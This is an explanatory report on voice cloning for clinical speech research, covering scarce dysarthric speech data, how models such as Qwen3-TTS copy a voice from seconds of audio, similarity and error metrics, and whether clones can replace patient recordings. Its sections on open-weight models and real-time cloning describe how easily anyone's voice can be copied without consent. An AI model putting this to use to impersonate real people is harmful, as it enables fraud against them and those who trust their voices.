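# Voice cloning for clinical speech research: consent, privacy law and the risk of impersonation

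## What is voice cloning, and why do clinical researchers use it?

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Someone gives a model a recording of the person talking, types a sentence the person never said, and gets back audio of that sentence in the person's voice. Many current systems do zero-shot cloning, which means they work from one short recording, called the reference clip, without retraining on that speaker. A few seconds can be enough. A related technique, voice conversion, starts with recorded speech instead of text and changes the voice while keeping the words and their timing.

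Some patients want the technology for themselves. People with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive disease of the nerves that control the muscles) have for years recorded their voices so that a speaking device can use them once speech fails. This practice, called voice banking, used to require several hours of good recordings. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, cloned the voices of 26 people with tongue cancer from recordings of roughly a minute or less, made before surgery. Nishio, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *A Voice Conversion System from Electrolarynx Speech to Preoperative Patient's Speech*, developed software for a patient who spoke with an electrolarynx (a handheld buzzer that stands in for the vocal cords) after surgeons removed their larynx. The software made the patient's speech sound more like their voice before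 the operation.

Researchers have another reason. They need recordings of ill people speaking, or of patients talking to doctors, and they cannot get enough of them.

### Why clinical speech is scarce

Dysarthria is impaired speech caused by poor control of the muscles used to speak, including those of the tongue, lips and larynx. It occurs in conditions such as cerebral palsy, ALS and Parkinson's disease, and it does not affect the speaker's command of language. Speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, transcribes dysarthric speech poorly. This is a particular problem because many people with dysarthria also find a keyboard or touch screen hard to use.

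The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a patient says "I would like to see the doctor on Monday morning", which is ten words, and the software writes "I would like to be doctor on a Monday morning". The software has replaced "see" with "be", left out "the" and added "a", so the WER is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

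*The TORGO database of acoustic and articulatory speech from speakers with dysarthria* (Rudzicz, Namasivayam and Wolff, 2011) cited a word error rate (WER) of 97.5% for severely dysarthric speakers, against 15.5% for the general population. Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of OpenAI's Whisper models on dysarthric speakers without first training it on such speech. The WER was below 3% for two mildly affected speakers and 82% for the most severely affected one.

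More recordings improve speech recognition. Microsoft's recogniser became 18% to 60% more accurate on non-standard English, depending on the speaker's disability, after the company used recordings from the University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project (2025). But collecting such speech is slow because, according to Singh and colleagues, recruitment is difficult, speakers tire quickly, transcription is laborious, and labels such as the severity of the impairment need an expert's time.

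Many dysarthria studies, for example, still use the TORGO collection as their test bed. *TORGO Database of Dysarthric Articulation* (Rudzicz, Hirst and colleagues, 2012) reports about 23 hours of English speech from 8 speakers with dysarthria and 7 controls. Seven of the eight have cerebral palsy and one has ALS. A Toronto team recorded the participants between 2008 and 2010 as they read nonsense syllables, single words and sentences aloud and described pictures in their own words.

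The protocol called for three sessions per person. Staff first spent 20 to 30 minutes attaching sensors to the tongue and mouth, or markers to the face, and then recorded for at most an hour. A speech-language pathologist also rated each patient on 28 aspects of speech and mouth movement. Fatigue and poor breath control kept more severely affected patients from finishing some of those tasks. The patients' vowels lasted up to twice as long as the controls', so an hour of their speech contains fewer words.

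Only a small part of TORGO's 23 hours appears to be dysarthric speech. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), a study of speech recognition, counts 13.5 hours in TORGO, including the controls, of which 7.7 hours are single words. Its test set, a third of the dysarthric speech with silences removed, is one hour long, which implies roughly three hours of dysarthric speech altogether. TORGO was still a step forward, because earlier studies of dysarthric speakers usually had fewer than five participants, according to TORGO's creators.

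Bigger collections now exist, with conditions on their use. The Speech Accessibility Project offers 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people, but it asks every applicant for a signed agreement and a proposal, according to its *Conduct research through the project* page. It also cannot recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws. Collections can also shrink. UA-Speech, another standard set, began with 19 dysarthric speakers and now has 16; the University of Illinois' *UASpeech* page attributes the loss to withdrawn permission, corrupted data or both.

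*CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of the dysarthric speech that researchers can obtain, covering 31 collections and 2,057 speakers. Open licences cover only 8.2% of the hours, or 31.2% without the large and restricted Speech Accessibility Project, so most of the material requires an agreement either way. Severity ratings exist for 611 of the speakers, but they use several clinical scales, and there is no validated way to convert between them. Nearly two thirds of all the speakers are recorded in English, and only seven in Portuguese.

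The restrictions exist because a clinical recording exposes its speaker through both the sound of the voice and what the person says. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 datasets of between 52 and 1,223 people each, covering conditions from depression to cleft palate. One dataset consists of calls to a psychological hotline, where callers may give their names, where they live and their telephone numbers.

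Conversations between patients and doctors are even harder to obtain. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (2025) gives the example of a dataset called DoPaCo. Its makers could use real consultations only under tight restrictions and for a limited time, and could not share them. So they trained a text model on the transcripts and did the rest of their work on the dialogues it produced.

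Synthetic material is not limited in this way. *The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (2026), a contest for software that summarises long consultations, uses 8,800 wholly synthetic first visits to a doctor, totalling about 1,300 hours. That is more than the Speech Accessibility Project's package and over fifty times as much as TORGO.

### How software compares two voices

Both voice cloning and the privacy questions around it depend on measuring how alike two voices are. The basic tool is the speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A cloning model can use this list to set which voice it produces. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a cloning model that uses a list of 192 numbers.

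Speaker verification software computes an embedding for each of two recordings and measures how close they are to judge whether the same person is speaking. A high match score can count as success when researchers want a faithful clone, but as failure when they want to hide a patient's identity.

The verdict depends on the threshold the operator sets. A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more true matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent. For example, if the verifier rejects 50 of 1,000 pairs of recordings from the same person and accepts 50 of 1,000 pairs from different people, the EER is 5%. An EER of 50% is no better than chance.

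A higher EER therefore means better privacy. Muller and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found an average EER of 0.89% across more than 3,800 people with speech and voice disorders, so verifiers can recognise patients very well from unaltered recordings. Cui and colleagues chose to accept a disguised voice once the EER reaches 20%, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Four ways of making synthetic clinical speech

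"Synthetic" can describe very different datasets. The *Typology* separates datasets that alter real material from datasets of newly generated material, and places both on a continuum from real to synthetic. For speech, it helps to ask separately where the voice and the health information come from, because they need not come from the same person.

| Method | Voice the listener hears | Real health information in the audio |
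|---|---|---|
| Cloning the patient to say new sentences | The patient's | The patient's: the illness is audible, the words are new |
| Converting the patient's recording | A donor's or a ready-made voice | The patient's: the audible illness and everything the patient said |
| Cloning volunteers or actors for an invented consultation | The volunteer's or actor's | None |
| Using designed voices | No one real person's | None, if the script is invented |

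Singh and colleagues took a single clip, averaging 7.2 seconds, from each dysarthric speaker in TORGO and used a model to generate 18 hours of new speech in those voices, reading sentences from audiobooks. The patients never said these sentences, but the synthetic speech is meant to reproduce both their voices and their impairment. It may not reproduce the dysarthria faithfully, because a model that learned mostly from healthy speakers may smooth out the irregularities that researchers want.

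**Converting the patient's recording.** In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to replace every speaker's voice in the TORGO dataset with a ready-made voice of the same gender. They call this speech-to-speech voice cloning, although the output is not meant to sound like the patient. A speech-language pathologist could still hear the dysarthria in the converted recordings.

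Researchers disagree about how much privacy this gives the patient. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that synthetic data fits well with HIPAA and the GDPR because researchers need to handle less sensitive information. HIPAA is the US law that governs health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors, and the GDPR is the European Union's general law on personal data. Muller and colleagues are much stricter about converted recordings. Their own conversions replace the patient's voice with a healthy donor's but keep the words, timing, articulation and melody of the speech. They treat the result as the original recording in a different voice, subject to all the same restrictions. Otherwise, they point out, people could use conversion to get around restrictions on the audio. Their position is stronger on the narrow question of what the file contains, because changing the voice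 does not remove a name or diagnosis that the patient says aloud.

*Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (Stolte and Fetzer, 2026) describes creating German counselling conversations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections without using patient data, since hardly anyone would agree to share real ones. One language model filled in a medical history form for a fictional patient, and a second wrote a matching conversation for less than a cent. A voice-cloning model then spoke the lines in the voices of real volunteers. Stolte and Fetzer withhold the audio because the clones are almost identical to the original voices.

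The voices may belong to people who did not volunteer for the project. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026), a Chinese system for spoken medical advice, drew on about 2,000 speakers in public speech collections, matched them to imagined patients by age and gender, and produced a dataset of 198,000 samples. *SIMAX* (2026), which simulates consultations in five English accents, took its patients' voices from Common Voice, a public collection of donated speech. Such a donor discloses no health information, but a listener may hear the donor's voice describing symptoms the donor never had.

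A designed voice is a synthetic voice that is not modelled on any one real person. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) creates one from a user's written description of the speaker. It was trained on speech from films, so it learned from real voices, but it is not supposed to reproduce any one of them. Some systems, such as the one in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), can either clone a voice from a recording or design one from text, so you can't tell from the software's name alone whether a dataset contains a real person's voice.

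Ready-made voices from a vendor are easy to mistake for designed ones. *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand medical audio, uses 151 voices from the ElevenLabs library. *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026) uses an OpenAI speech model to voice clinical dialogues, because HIPAA restricts the release of real clinical audio. Either kind of voice could in principle derive from one actual speaker, and researchers who need to know whether it does have to ask the vendor. They also need to check whether the script comes from a real consultation, because even a designed voice reading it out would disclose what the patient said.

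Some methods fit none of the four rows. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) combined healthy speakers' voices with patterns of dysarthria that a model had learned from patients. Muller and colleagues built eight collections in a similar way. They trained a small add-on to a speech model on dysarthric recordings, then generated new sentences in healthy donors' voices. The output sounds like the donor and contains no patient's recording, but it retains a learned description of how patients articulate. The terms on which researchers may share it depend on the patients' recordings, the donors' recordings and the source of the text. Muller and colleagues release none of this audio.

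## How does a model copy a voice from a few seconds of speech?

Many current cloning models predict the next piece of sound from the pieces before it, much as a chatbot's language model predicts the next piece of a text. One example is Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech (TTS) model that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in January 2026. It is a useful example because anyone can download it and the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes its parts. The model turns audio into pieces called tokens, predicts the tokens for a new sentence, and turns those back into sound.

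### From sound to tokens and back

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. At 24,000 numbers per second, a common rate for speech models, a three-second clip contains 72,000, too many for a language model to predict one by one. Qwen3-TTS therefore compresses the audio into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in a fixed table called a codebook.

The tokeniser, the part that does the compressing, cuts the audio into 12.5 frames per second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. It describes every frame with 16 tokens, one from each of 16 codebooks:

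12.5 frames per second × 16 tokens per frame = 200 tokens per second

A three-second reference clip becomes about 600 tokens. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, so a token takes 11 bits and a second of speech takes 2,200. A second of uncompressed 16-bit audio takes 384,000 bits, about 175 times as many.

The first codebook mostly captures what the person is saying. The other 15 capture how it sounds, including the voice and the melody of the speech. They do this through residual vector quantisation, in which each step records what the previous steps left over, much like writing 7.36 as 7, then 0.3, then 0.06. The codebooks use lists of numbers instead of single digits.

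Converting speech into tokens loses very little of the voice. The Qwen team converted 2,620 recordings into tokens and back into audio, and speaker verification software gave the copies an average similarity to the originals of 0.95 out of 1. A file of tokens made from a patient's clip is therefore, in practice, still a recording of that patient's voice.

The language model generates the speech for a new sentence one frame at a time. Its main network uses the text and the tokens of all earlier frames to predict the first token of the next frame. A second module predicts the remaining 15, and the process repeats for the next 80 milliseconds of audio. "I would like to see the doctor on Monday morning" takes about three seconds to say, so the main network runs about 38 times and the model again produces about 600 tokens.

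A decoder then converts the tokens into a sound wave. It needs only the tokens that have arrived so far, so playback can begin long before the model finishes the sentence.

The Qwen team trained the model once, on more than 5 million hours of speech in 10 languages, and then adjusted it using automatic scoring rules and people's preferences between pairs of outputs. After this training, the model can continue speech in voices that were not in its training data.

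### Two ways of supplying the voice

Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from a speaker embedding alone. The model's speaker encoder computes the embedding from a clip the user provides, and the model generates the new sentence to match it. According to the documentation page *voice clone prompt*, this mode ignores the clip's tokens and needs no transcript.

Alternatively, the user can provide the clip with its transcript. The software puts the transcript before the new sentence and the clip's tokens at the start of the audio, so the input resembles a recording of one person reading both texts, cut off after the first. The model generates the cloned speech by continuing this recording, and the most likely continuation is the same person reading the new sentence in the same room. Qwen3-TTS also uses the speaker embedding in this mode.

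The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* recommends using the raw clip to preserve prosody, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* notes that a raw clip also carries over the recording conditions, so a clip from an echoing room can produce an echoing clone.

An embedding probably keeps much less of a person's manner of speaking. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 11 measurable features of a recording from its embedding. They predicted average pitch and voice quality fairly well, but mostly could not predict the speed of speech, the length of vowel-like sounds or the variation in pitch and loudness. They tested embeddings built for speaker verification. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-TTS's encoder together with the rest of the model, so that encoder may retain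 more.

This matters for dysarthria, because its signs include slow speech and long vowels. Using the clip with its transcript looks like the better choice for reproducing the impairment. But the transcript must be accurate, and speech recognisers often fail on dysarthric speech, so a person may have to write it.

It is less clear which method gives the closer likeness. Zyphra, which makes ZONOS3-Mini, tested both on a 100-point similarity scale. Qwen3-TTS scored 78.4 with the clip and transcript and 68.7 without the transcript, while ZONOS3-Mini scored higher from an embedding (81.2) than from a raw clip (69.8). The scoring method may partly explain the difference, because it compares embeddings and so may favour a model that works from one.

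A laboratory that deletes a patient's recording but keeps the embedding a cloning model made from it can still generate speech in that patient's voice.

### How researchers measure likeness

The usual score is the cosine similarity between two speaker embeddings, one from the real voice and one from the clone. It measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

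The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the real voice gave (3, 4) and the clone gave (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The highest possible score is 1, for lists that point in the same direction, and the lowest is −1. Real embeddings are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

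A high score from speaker verification software does not prove that a clone would fool a listener. The software is trained to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, not to judge how alike two voices sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained verifiers in 35 different ways and compared each one's scores with human ratings of 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers. More accurate verifiers did not agree more closely with the listeners. The correlation between a verifier's equal error rate and its agreement with listeners was 0.07, close to zero.

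The verifier that agreed best with listeners described each voice with only three numbers and verified speakers poorly, with an equal error rate of about 20%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because people compare voices along a few broad dimensions, while accurate verifiers spread speakers over many. Their test included no cloned speech, so it shows that a verifier's score is a poor guide to perceived likeness in general, but not how poor a guide it is for clones.

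The score also depends on things other than the voice. Carbonneau and colleagues split each person's genuine recordings into two groups and measured how well seven verifiers could tell the groups apart. Since the voice was the same, the equal error rate should have been 50%, and it was when the split was random. It fell to between 30% and 39% when they separated short recordings from long ones. When they compared clean recordings with copies containing noise as loud as the speech, it fell to 10% or less, so the verifiers mostly treated the noisy copies as recordings of other people. A clean clone of a noisy clip can therefore get a low score even if it sounds just like the speaker.

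The score also leaves out much of what a listener might notice, such as an odd rhythm, so only listening tests can show whether people are fooled.

### From VALL-E to the 2026 models

The current approach dates from January 2023, when Wang, Chen and colleagues presented Microsoft's VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. Earlier systems had learned from at most about 600 hours of speech and did poorly on unfamiliar voices. VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, and it could copy a new voice from a three-second clip and its transcript, keeping the clip's emotion and echo. It represented each second of speech as 75 frames of 8 tokens, one from each codebook. That makes 600 tokens per second, three times as many as Qwen3-TTS uses.

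VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and its word error rate (WER) was 5.9%, against 2.2% for real recordings. Its similarity score was 0.580, while two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.754. Listeners noticed much less of a difference, rating VALL-E's likeness to the speaker 4.38 out of 5 and that of real recordings 4.5. A mediocre similarity score therefore does not prove that a clone sounds wrong. Wang and colleagues warned that people could misuse the model to impersonate someone or to deceive voice identification systems.

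Microsoft claimed "human parity" in the title of *VALL-E 2* (2024), which still worked from a clip and its transcript. Since then, developers have increased the training data more than eightyfold, added languages and made the models fast enough for conversation. Some have also replaced tokens with continuous values. F5-TTS, for example, generates these values for a whole utterance in parallel, and VoxCPM2 predicts them piece by piece. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* that no design is best at everything.

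On clear, short English sentences, the best models now make almost no errors that a speech recogniser can detect. The standard test, Seed-TTS, gives a model a short clip and a new sentence to speak, then transcribes the output. Qwen3-TTS has a word error rate of 1.24%, and in October *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) still listed it as the most accurate system in its comparison, just ahead of JoyAI's own model at 1.27%. Such gaps are too small to mean much. *GEPARD* (2026), which presents another model, reports a rate of 1.7% from its own test of Qwen3-TTS.

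Xiang and colleagues list results for other systems on the same English test, with similarity scores from two verifiers, WavLM and ERes2Net:

| Voice source | WER | Similarity (WavLM) | Similarity (ERes2Net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| Dots.TTS | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 0.762 | 0.815 |
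| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 2.21% | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| F5-TTS | 1.83% | 0.647 | 0.742 |

The two verifiers rank the systems differently. LongCat-AudioDiT comes first with WavLM but fourth with ERes2Net. CosyVoice 3 scores below real recordings with WavLM and well above them with ERes2Net, while VoxCPM2 does the reverse. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, Xiang and colleagues' own model, comes first only with ERes2Net, the verifier they use for most of their other tests.

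Different verifiers score similarity on different scales. In *CLEAR* (2025), F5-TTS scores 0.66 with one verifier and 0.958 with another, although both verifiers are versions of WavLM. A similarity score therefore means little unless the researchers name the verifier and also give its score for real recordings.

Several clones in the table score higher than real recordings of the same person, although a clone can't be more like the speaker's voice than the voice itself. One likely reason is that a clone can copy the microphone and room of the reference clip, while a second real recording may differ in both. Another is that developers now train their models to score well. Xiang and colleagues rewarded their model for high speaker similarity, and Zyphra used the same verifier to reward ZONOS3-Mini during training and to test it afterwards.

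A low WER can also be misleading. Xiang and colleagues found that pushing it lower made the speech less natural and expressive. For clones of dysarthric speakers, a very low WER could even be a bad sign, because the model might have removed the impairment.

The models also work with poor recordings. Xiang and colleagues tested 894 cases in which the reference clip was noisy, echoing or unclear. Most of the unclear clips were of telephone quality. Qwen3-TTS's error rate was between 2.0% and 2.9%, depending on the type of clip, so someone with only a bad phone recording can still produce intelligible speech. Qwen3-TTS did worse in Zyphra's test of 35 languages, with an average error rate of about 20%, largely because it officially supports only 10 of them. The best system in that test, Fish Audio Drama 3, had an average error rate of 4.7%.

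### What a user now needs

People no longer need an account with a cloning company to clone a voice. The Qwen team released the weights of Qwen3-TTS, the numbers that make up the trained model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. The smaller cloning version has 0.9 billion parameters, or roughly 1.8 gigabytes, and Qwen's download page showed 534,049 downloads in one month. The sample code on that page fits on one screen. It takes a clip, its transcript and a new sentence, and does not check whether the speaker agreed.

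Some models run on ordinary hardware. ZONOS3-Mini, whose weights are also free to download, generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air laptop. The first sound arrives in under 0.8 seconds on the phone and under 0.45 seconds on the laptop. On clean recordings in four languages, its quality was close to that of the commercial service ElevenLabs v4, with a word error rate of 2.55% against 2.07% and a similarity score of 83.1 against 82.9.

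More powerful machines respond faster. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model produced its first sound after 97 milliseconds on the Qwen team's own system, or 299 milliseconds when it handled six requests at once. ZONOS3-Mini took 85 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip. When the cloning step takes about a tenth of a second, it adds little delay to a live phone call, although the caller still needs time to type or generate the words.

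Safeguards that depend on a company's terms of service are weaker when people can run the model on their own computers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts and ask customers to confirm that they have permission. It can't do any of this once the model is on someone else's computer.

Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Microsoft published the text-to-speech code on 25 August 2025 and removed it less than two weeks later. It explained in a notice dated 5 September that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". But users had kept copies, and in November 2026 Zyphra included a version of VibeVoice in its comparison of cloning systems.

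Clinical researchers also benefit from open models, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' voices to an outside company. The hospital then has to set and enforce its own rules on whose voices its staff may clone, because no supplier is checking.

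## Can cloned speech replace recordings of patients?

Cloned speech can replace some recordings of patients, mainly for training software when researchers already have a little real speech. It is a poor substitute for recordings of the most severely affected speakers, because clones tend to sound healthier than the people they copy.

### Training a speech recogniser on clones

The most direct comparison comes from Singh and colleagues, who cloned the voices of the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. They used an open model, Higgs Audio V2, and cloned each voice from a clip of the speaker saying "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". They then fine-tuned (further trained) separate copies of a Whisper model on 15 hours of the cloned speech, on real TORGO recordings, and on a mixture of the two. They tested each copy on real TORGO recordings that were not in its training data.

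Cloned speech reduced the word error rate from 31.62% to 26.00%. Real recordings reduced it to 24.44%, and a mixture of the two reduced it to 25.12%. The clones therefore gave nearly four fifths of the improvement that real recordings gave, and adding them to the real recordings made the result slightly worse.

The results for individual speakers vary much more. The paper does not give the number of test words per speaker, but the counts below reproduce all its percentages exactly, including the overall ones:

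| Speaker | Severity | Test words (inferred) | Before fine-tuning | Real speech | Clones | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M04 | Severe | 181 | 82.32% | 60.22% | 63.54% | 62.43% |
| F01 | Moderate-severe | 60 | 76.67% | 63.33% | 48.33% | 43.33% |
| M01 | Moderate-severe | 212 | 45.28% | 27.83% | 34.43% | 35.38% |
| M02 | Moderate-severe | 240 | 42.08% | 35.42% | 37.08% | 33.75% |
| M05 | Moderate | 63 | 23.81% | 26.98% | 33.33% | 30.16% |
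| F03 | Mild | 315 | 15.56% | 14.60% | 14.60% | 15.24% |
| F04 | Mild | 189 | 2.65% | 1.59% | 3.17% | 2.65% |
| M03 | Mild | 217 | 2.76% | 1.84% | 2.30% | 1.84% |
| All | | 1,477 | 31.62% | 24.44% | 26.00% | 25.12% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise the three moderate-severe speakers, for whom training Whisper on clones gave a lower average word error rate (39.95%) than training on real speech (42.19%). Training on both gave 37.49%. But the advantage of clones over real speech depends on F01, whose test had only about 60 words. Whisper made nine fewer errors on her speech after training on clones than on real recordings. For M01 and M02, real recordings worked better. The average gives F01's 60 words as much weight as M02's 240. If every word counts equally, as it does in the overall figures, real speech does better than clones, with an error rate of 35.5% compared with 37.3%.

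For speaker M05, the word error rate rose from 23.81% to 33.33% after fine-tuning on clones. The six extra errors in about 63 words could be chance, but the rate was also higher than before fine-tuning with every other amount of cloned speech, from 5 to 50 hours. Singh and colleagues found that the speaker embeddings of his clones were unusually scattered, so the cloning model may not have captured his voice well. They also suggest that fine-tuning on clones can impair Whisper's already good recognition of fairly intelligible speakers.

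Adding cloned speech reduced Whisper's errors only up to a point. The overall word error rate fell from 30.81% with 5 hours of clones to 26.00% with 15, then rose to 28.37% with 50, perhaps because Whisper began to learn the quirks of the cloning model. Fifteen hours gave the lowest rate in this test, but 20 hours gave 26.47%, a difference of about seven word errors, which is too small to establish 15 hours as a general rule.

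### What eight speakers can show

To estimate the uncertainty, Singh and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the eight speakers and recalculated the results. Clones cut the WER by between 1.2 and 11.6 percentage points, and real recordings by between 2.0 and 13.7. The range for clones excludes zero, so they probably reduce errors for speakers like these eight. The two ranges overlap too much to show which works better.

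The TORGO test also uses the same eight people whose voices the model cloned. It suggests that cloning a patient's voice from a single recorded sentence can make a recogniser more accurate for that patient, which is valuable when patients tire quickly. It can't show whether the clones improve accuracy for patients whose voices the model hasn't cloned.

Singh and colleagues tested speech recognition on 500 recordings of 58 people from the Speech Accessibility Project. Training on clones reduced the word error rate (WER) from 14.5% to 12.8%, while training on real TORGO recordings barely changed it (14.4%). The gain was largest for people with cerebral palsy, whose WER fell from 54.7% to 41.6% with clones and to 48.9% with real speech. Seven of the eight TORGO speakers also have cerebral palsy. For people with ALS, real speech did slightly better than clones, with a WER of 15.3% against 15.7%.

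The choice of text may explain part of this success. The 58 people read sentences from novels and the clones read sentences from audiobooks, whereas the TORGO recordings contain phonetically balanced test sentences. Training on similar prose may have helped Whisper regardless of the voice. Training it on healthy voices reading the same audiobook sentences would separate the effect of the text from that of the cloned voices, but Singh and colleagues did not include that comparison.

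### What a clone leaves out

In *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025) tested whether cloning preserves a speaker's impairment. They cloned TORGO speakers with F5-TTS and compared a speech recogniser's word error rate on the original clips and the clones. The error rate fell by 52 percentage points more for the most severely affected speakers than for healthy ones, and by 41 points more for the middle group. The patients' clones were far easier to understand than their original recordings, so much of the dysarthria had disappeared.

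A similarity score alone would not have shown this, because speaker verification software gave fairly steady scores at all levels of severity. A separate score for rhythm and melody was 10% to 13% lower for the two more severe groups than for healthy speakers.

Anuprabha and colleagues then trained a recogniser on real recordings, with and without clones. Adding clones lowered the WER for a mildly affected speaker from 53.0% to 36.7%, but raised it from 89.1% to 94.2% for a moderately affected speaker and from 87.5% to 94.2% for a severely affected one. They describe the last two changes as reductions, but the WERs they report went up. Clones raised accuracy on a simpler task, telling dysarthric speech from healthy speech, from 62.5% to 73.75%.

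Each severity level had only one test speaker, so these results are weak evidence on their own. But the moderately affected speaker was F01, who gained the most from clones in Singh and colleagues' study. In that study, Whisper was trained on clones of her own voice, whereas here the recogniser was trained only on other people's speech and clones of their voices. The studies also used different cloning models and recognisers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

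Ordinary cloning models tend to smooth out the unnatural pauses that Alzheimer's disease can cause in speech. One remedy is to train the cloning model on patients' speech first, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoSTA*. They trained software to detect the disease from recordings of 108 people describing a picture, half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 48 others. They then added clones to the training data in 37 versions, each based on a different transcript of what the participants had said. Clones from the standard CosyVoice 2 model improved detection in only 7 of the 37 versions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on speech from people with and without the disease, clones improved detection in 28.

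Liu and colleagues got the best accuracy with about one clone per real recording, and accuracy fell when they added more. Their final system was right 85.83% of the time, up from 81.67% without clones, a gain of two people out of 48. They built it from the settings that had scored highest, apparently on the same 48 people.

Clones may keep more of the signs of depression and anxiety. Polle, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal*, tested eight cloning models on recordings collected by the British company thymia. They measured detection by the AUC, which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so they calculated the share of the signal that survives cloning as:

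share kept = (AUC on clones − 0.5) ÷ (AUC on real speech − 0.5)

For example, if the software scored 0.70 on real speech and 0.68 on clones, the clones would have kept 0.18 ÷ 0.20, or 90%, of the signal above 0.50. The best models kept 93% to 94% for depression and anxiety.

Some of that signal is in the words. Clones that repeated people's own answers to a question about their mood typically kept 95% of it, compared with 66% when all the clones read the same neutral passage. For people originally recorded reading a set paragraph, the clones kept about 90% whichever text they read, so in that task they preserved something in the voice. Other researchers can't check this directly because the clinical recordings are not public.

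### Keeping the disorder and replacing the voice

Moëll and Sand Aronsson converted TORGO recordings into ready-made voices, and the converted speech keeps each patient's slurring and slow timing. This suits researchers who want to study the disorder and do not need the patient's own voice, but changing the voice does not by itself prove that nobody can recognise the patient.

One of the paper's two authors, a speech-language pathologist, judged 20 sessions of ten recordings each. Fifteen sessions were synthetic and five were real. The pathologist correctly recognised whether the speaker had dysarthria in all 20, but mistook six of the synthetic sessions for real ones. The paper reports this as 30%, or six of all 20 sessions. But only the 15 synthetic sessions could have passed as real, so the rate is 40%. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 64%.

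The evidence is thin because the study had only one judge, who also helped to write it, and because some of the recordings were isolated words, which are harder to judge than sentences. The conversion also introduced odd wordings into some synthetic sentences. These resembled paraphasias, the word errors typical of the language disorder aphasia, and helped the pathologist to spot the fakes. They are also a problem for research because paraphasias are not a sign of dysarthria, so the software had in effect added a symptom of a different disorder.

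Moëll and Sand Aronsson did not train any software on the converted recordings. Their test therefore shows that a specialist can still hear the dysarthria, but not that the recordings would work as well as the originals for training a recogniser or measuring a patient's decline.

### Invented consultations

Synthetic data has helped more with software that transcribes or summarises consultations, which has to cope with medical vocabulary and long conversations. In *Synthetic Doctor-Patient Dialogue Generation for Robust Medical ASR*, Liu and Liu (2026) had language models write consultations built around 124,000 medical terms. They produced the audio with cloned voices, varied accents and hospital noise, then fine-tuned Whisper on it without any real clinical recordings. Whisper's word error rate on 20,000 real recordings from ten clinics fell from 13.8% to 3.9%.

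Most of the gain seems to come from the large vocabulary. When Liu and Liu used 10,000 terms instead of 124,000, the word error rate on the real recordings was 10.9%. When they made one audio version of each dialogue instead of ten, the error rate was 4.3%, almost as good as the full system.

Liu and Liu's description of their dataset contains an error. They report that five language models each produced 100 dialogues for each of the 124,000 terms, and they give the total as 620 million. The correct product is 62 million, fewer than the 100 million dialogues they say they kept after filtering. This does not affect the test on real recordings, but it leaves unclear how much synthetic speech the result required.

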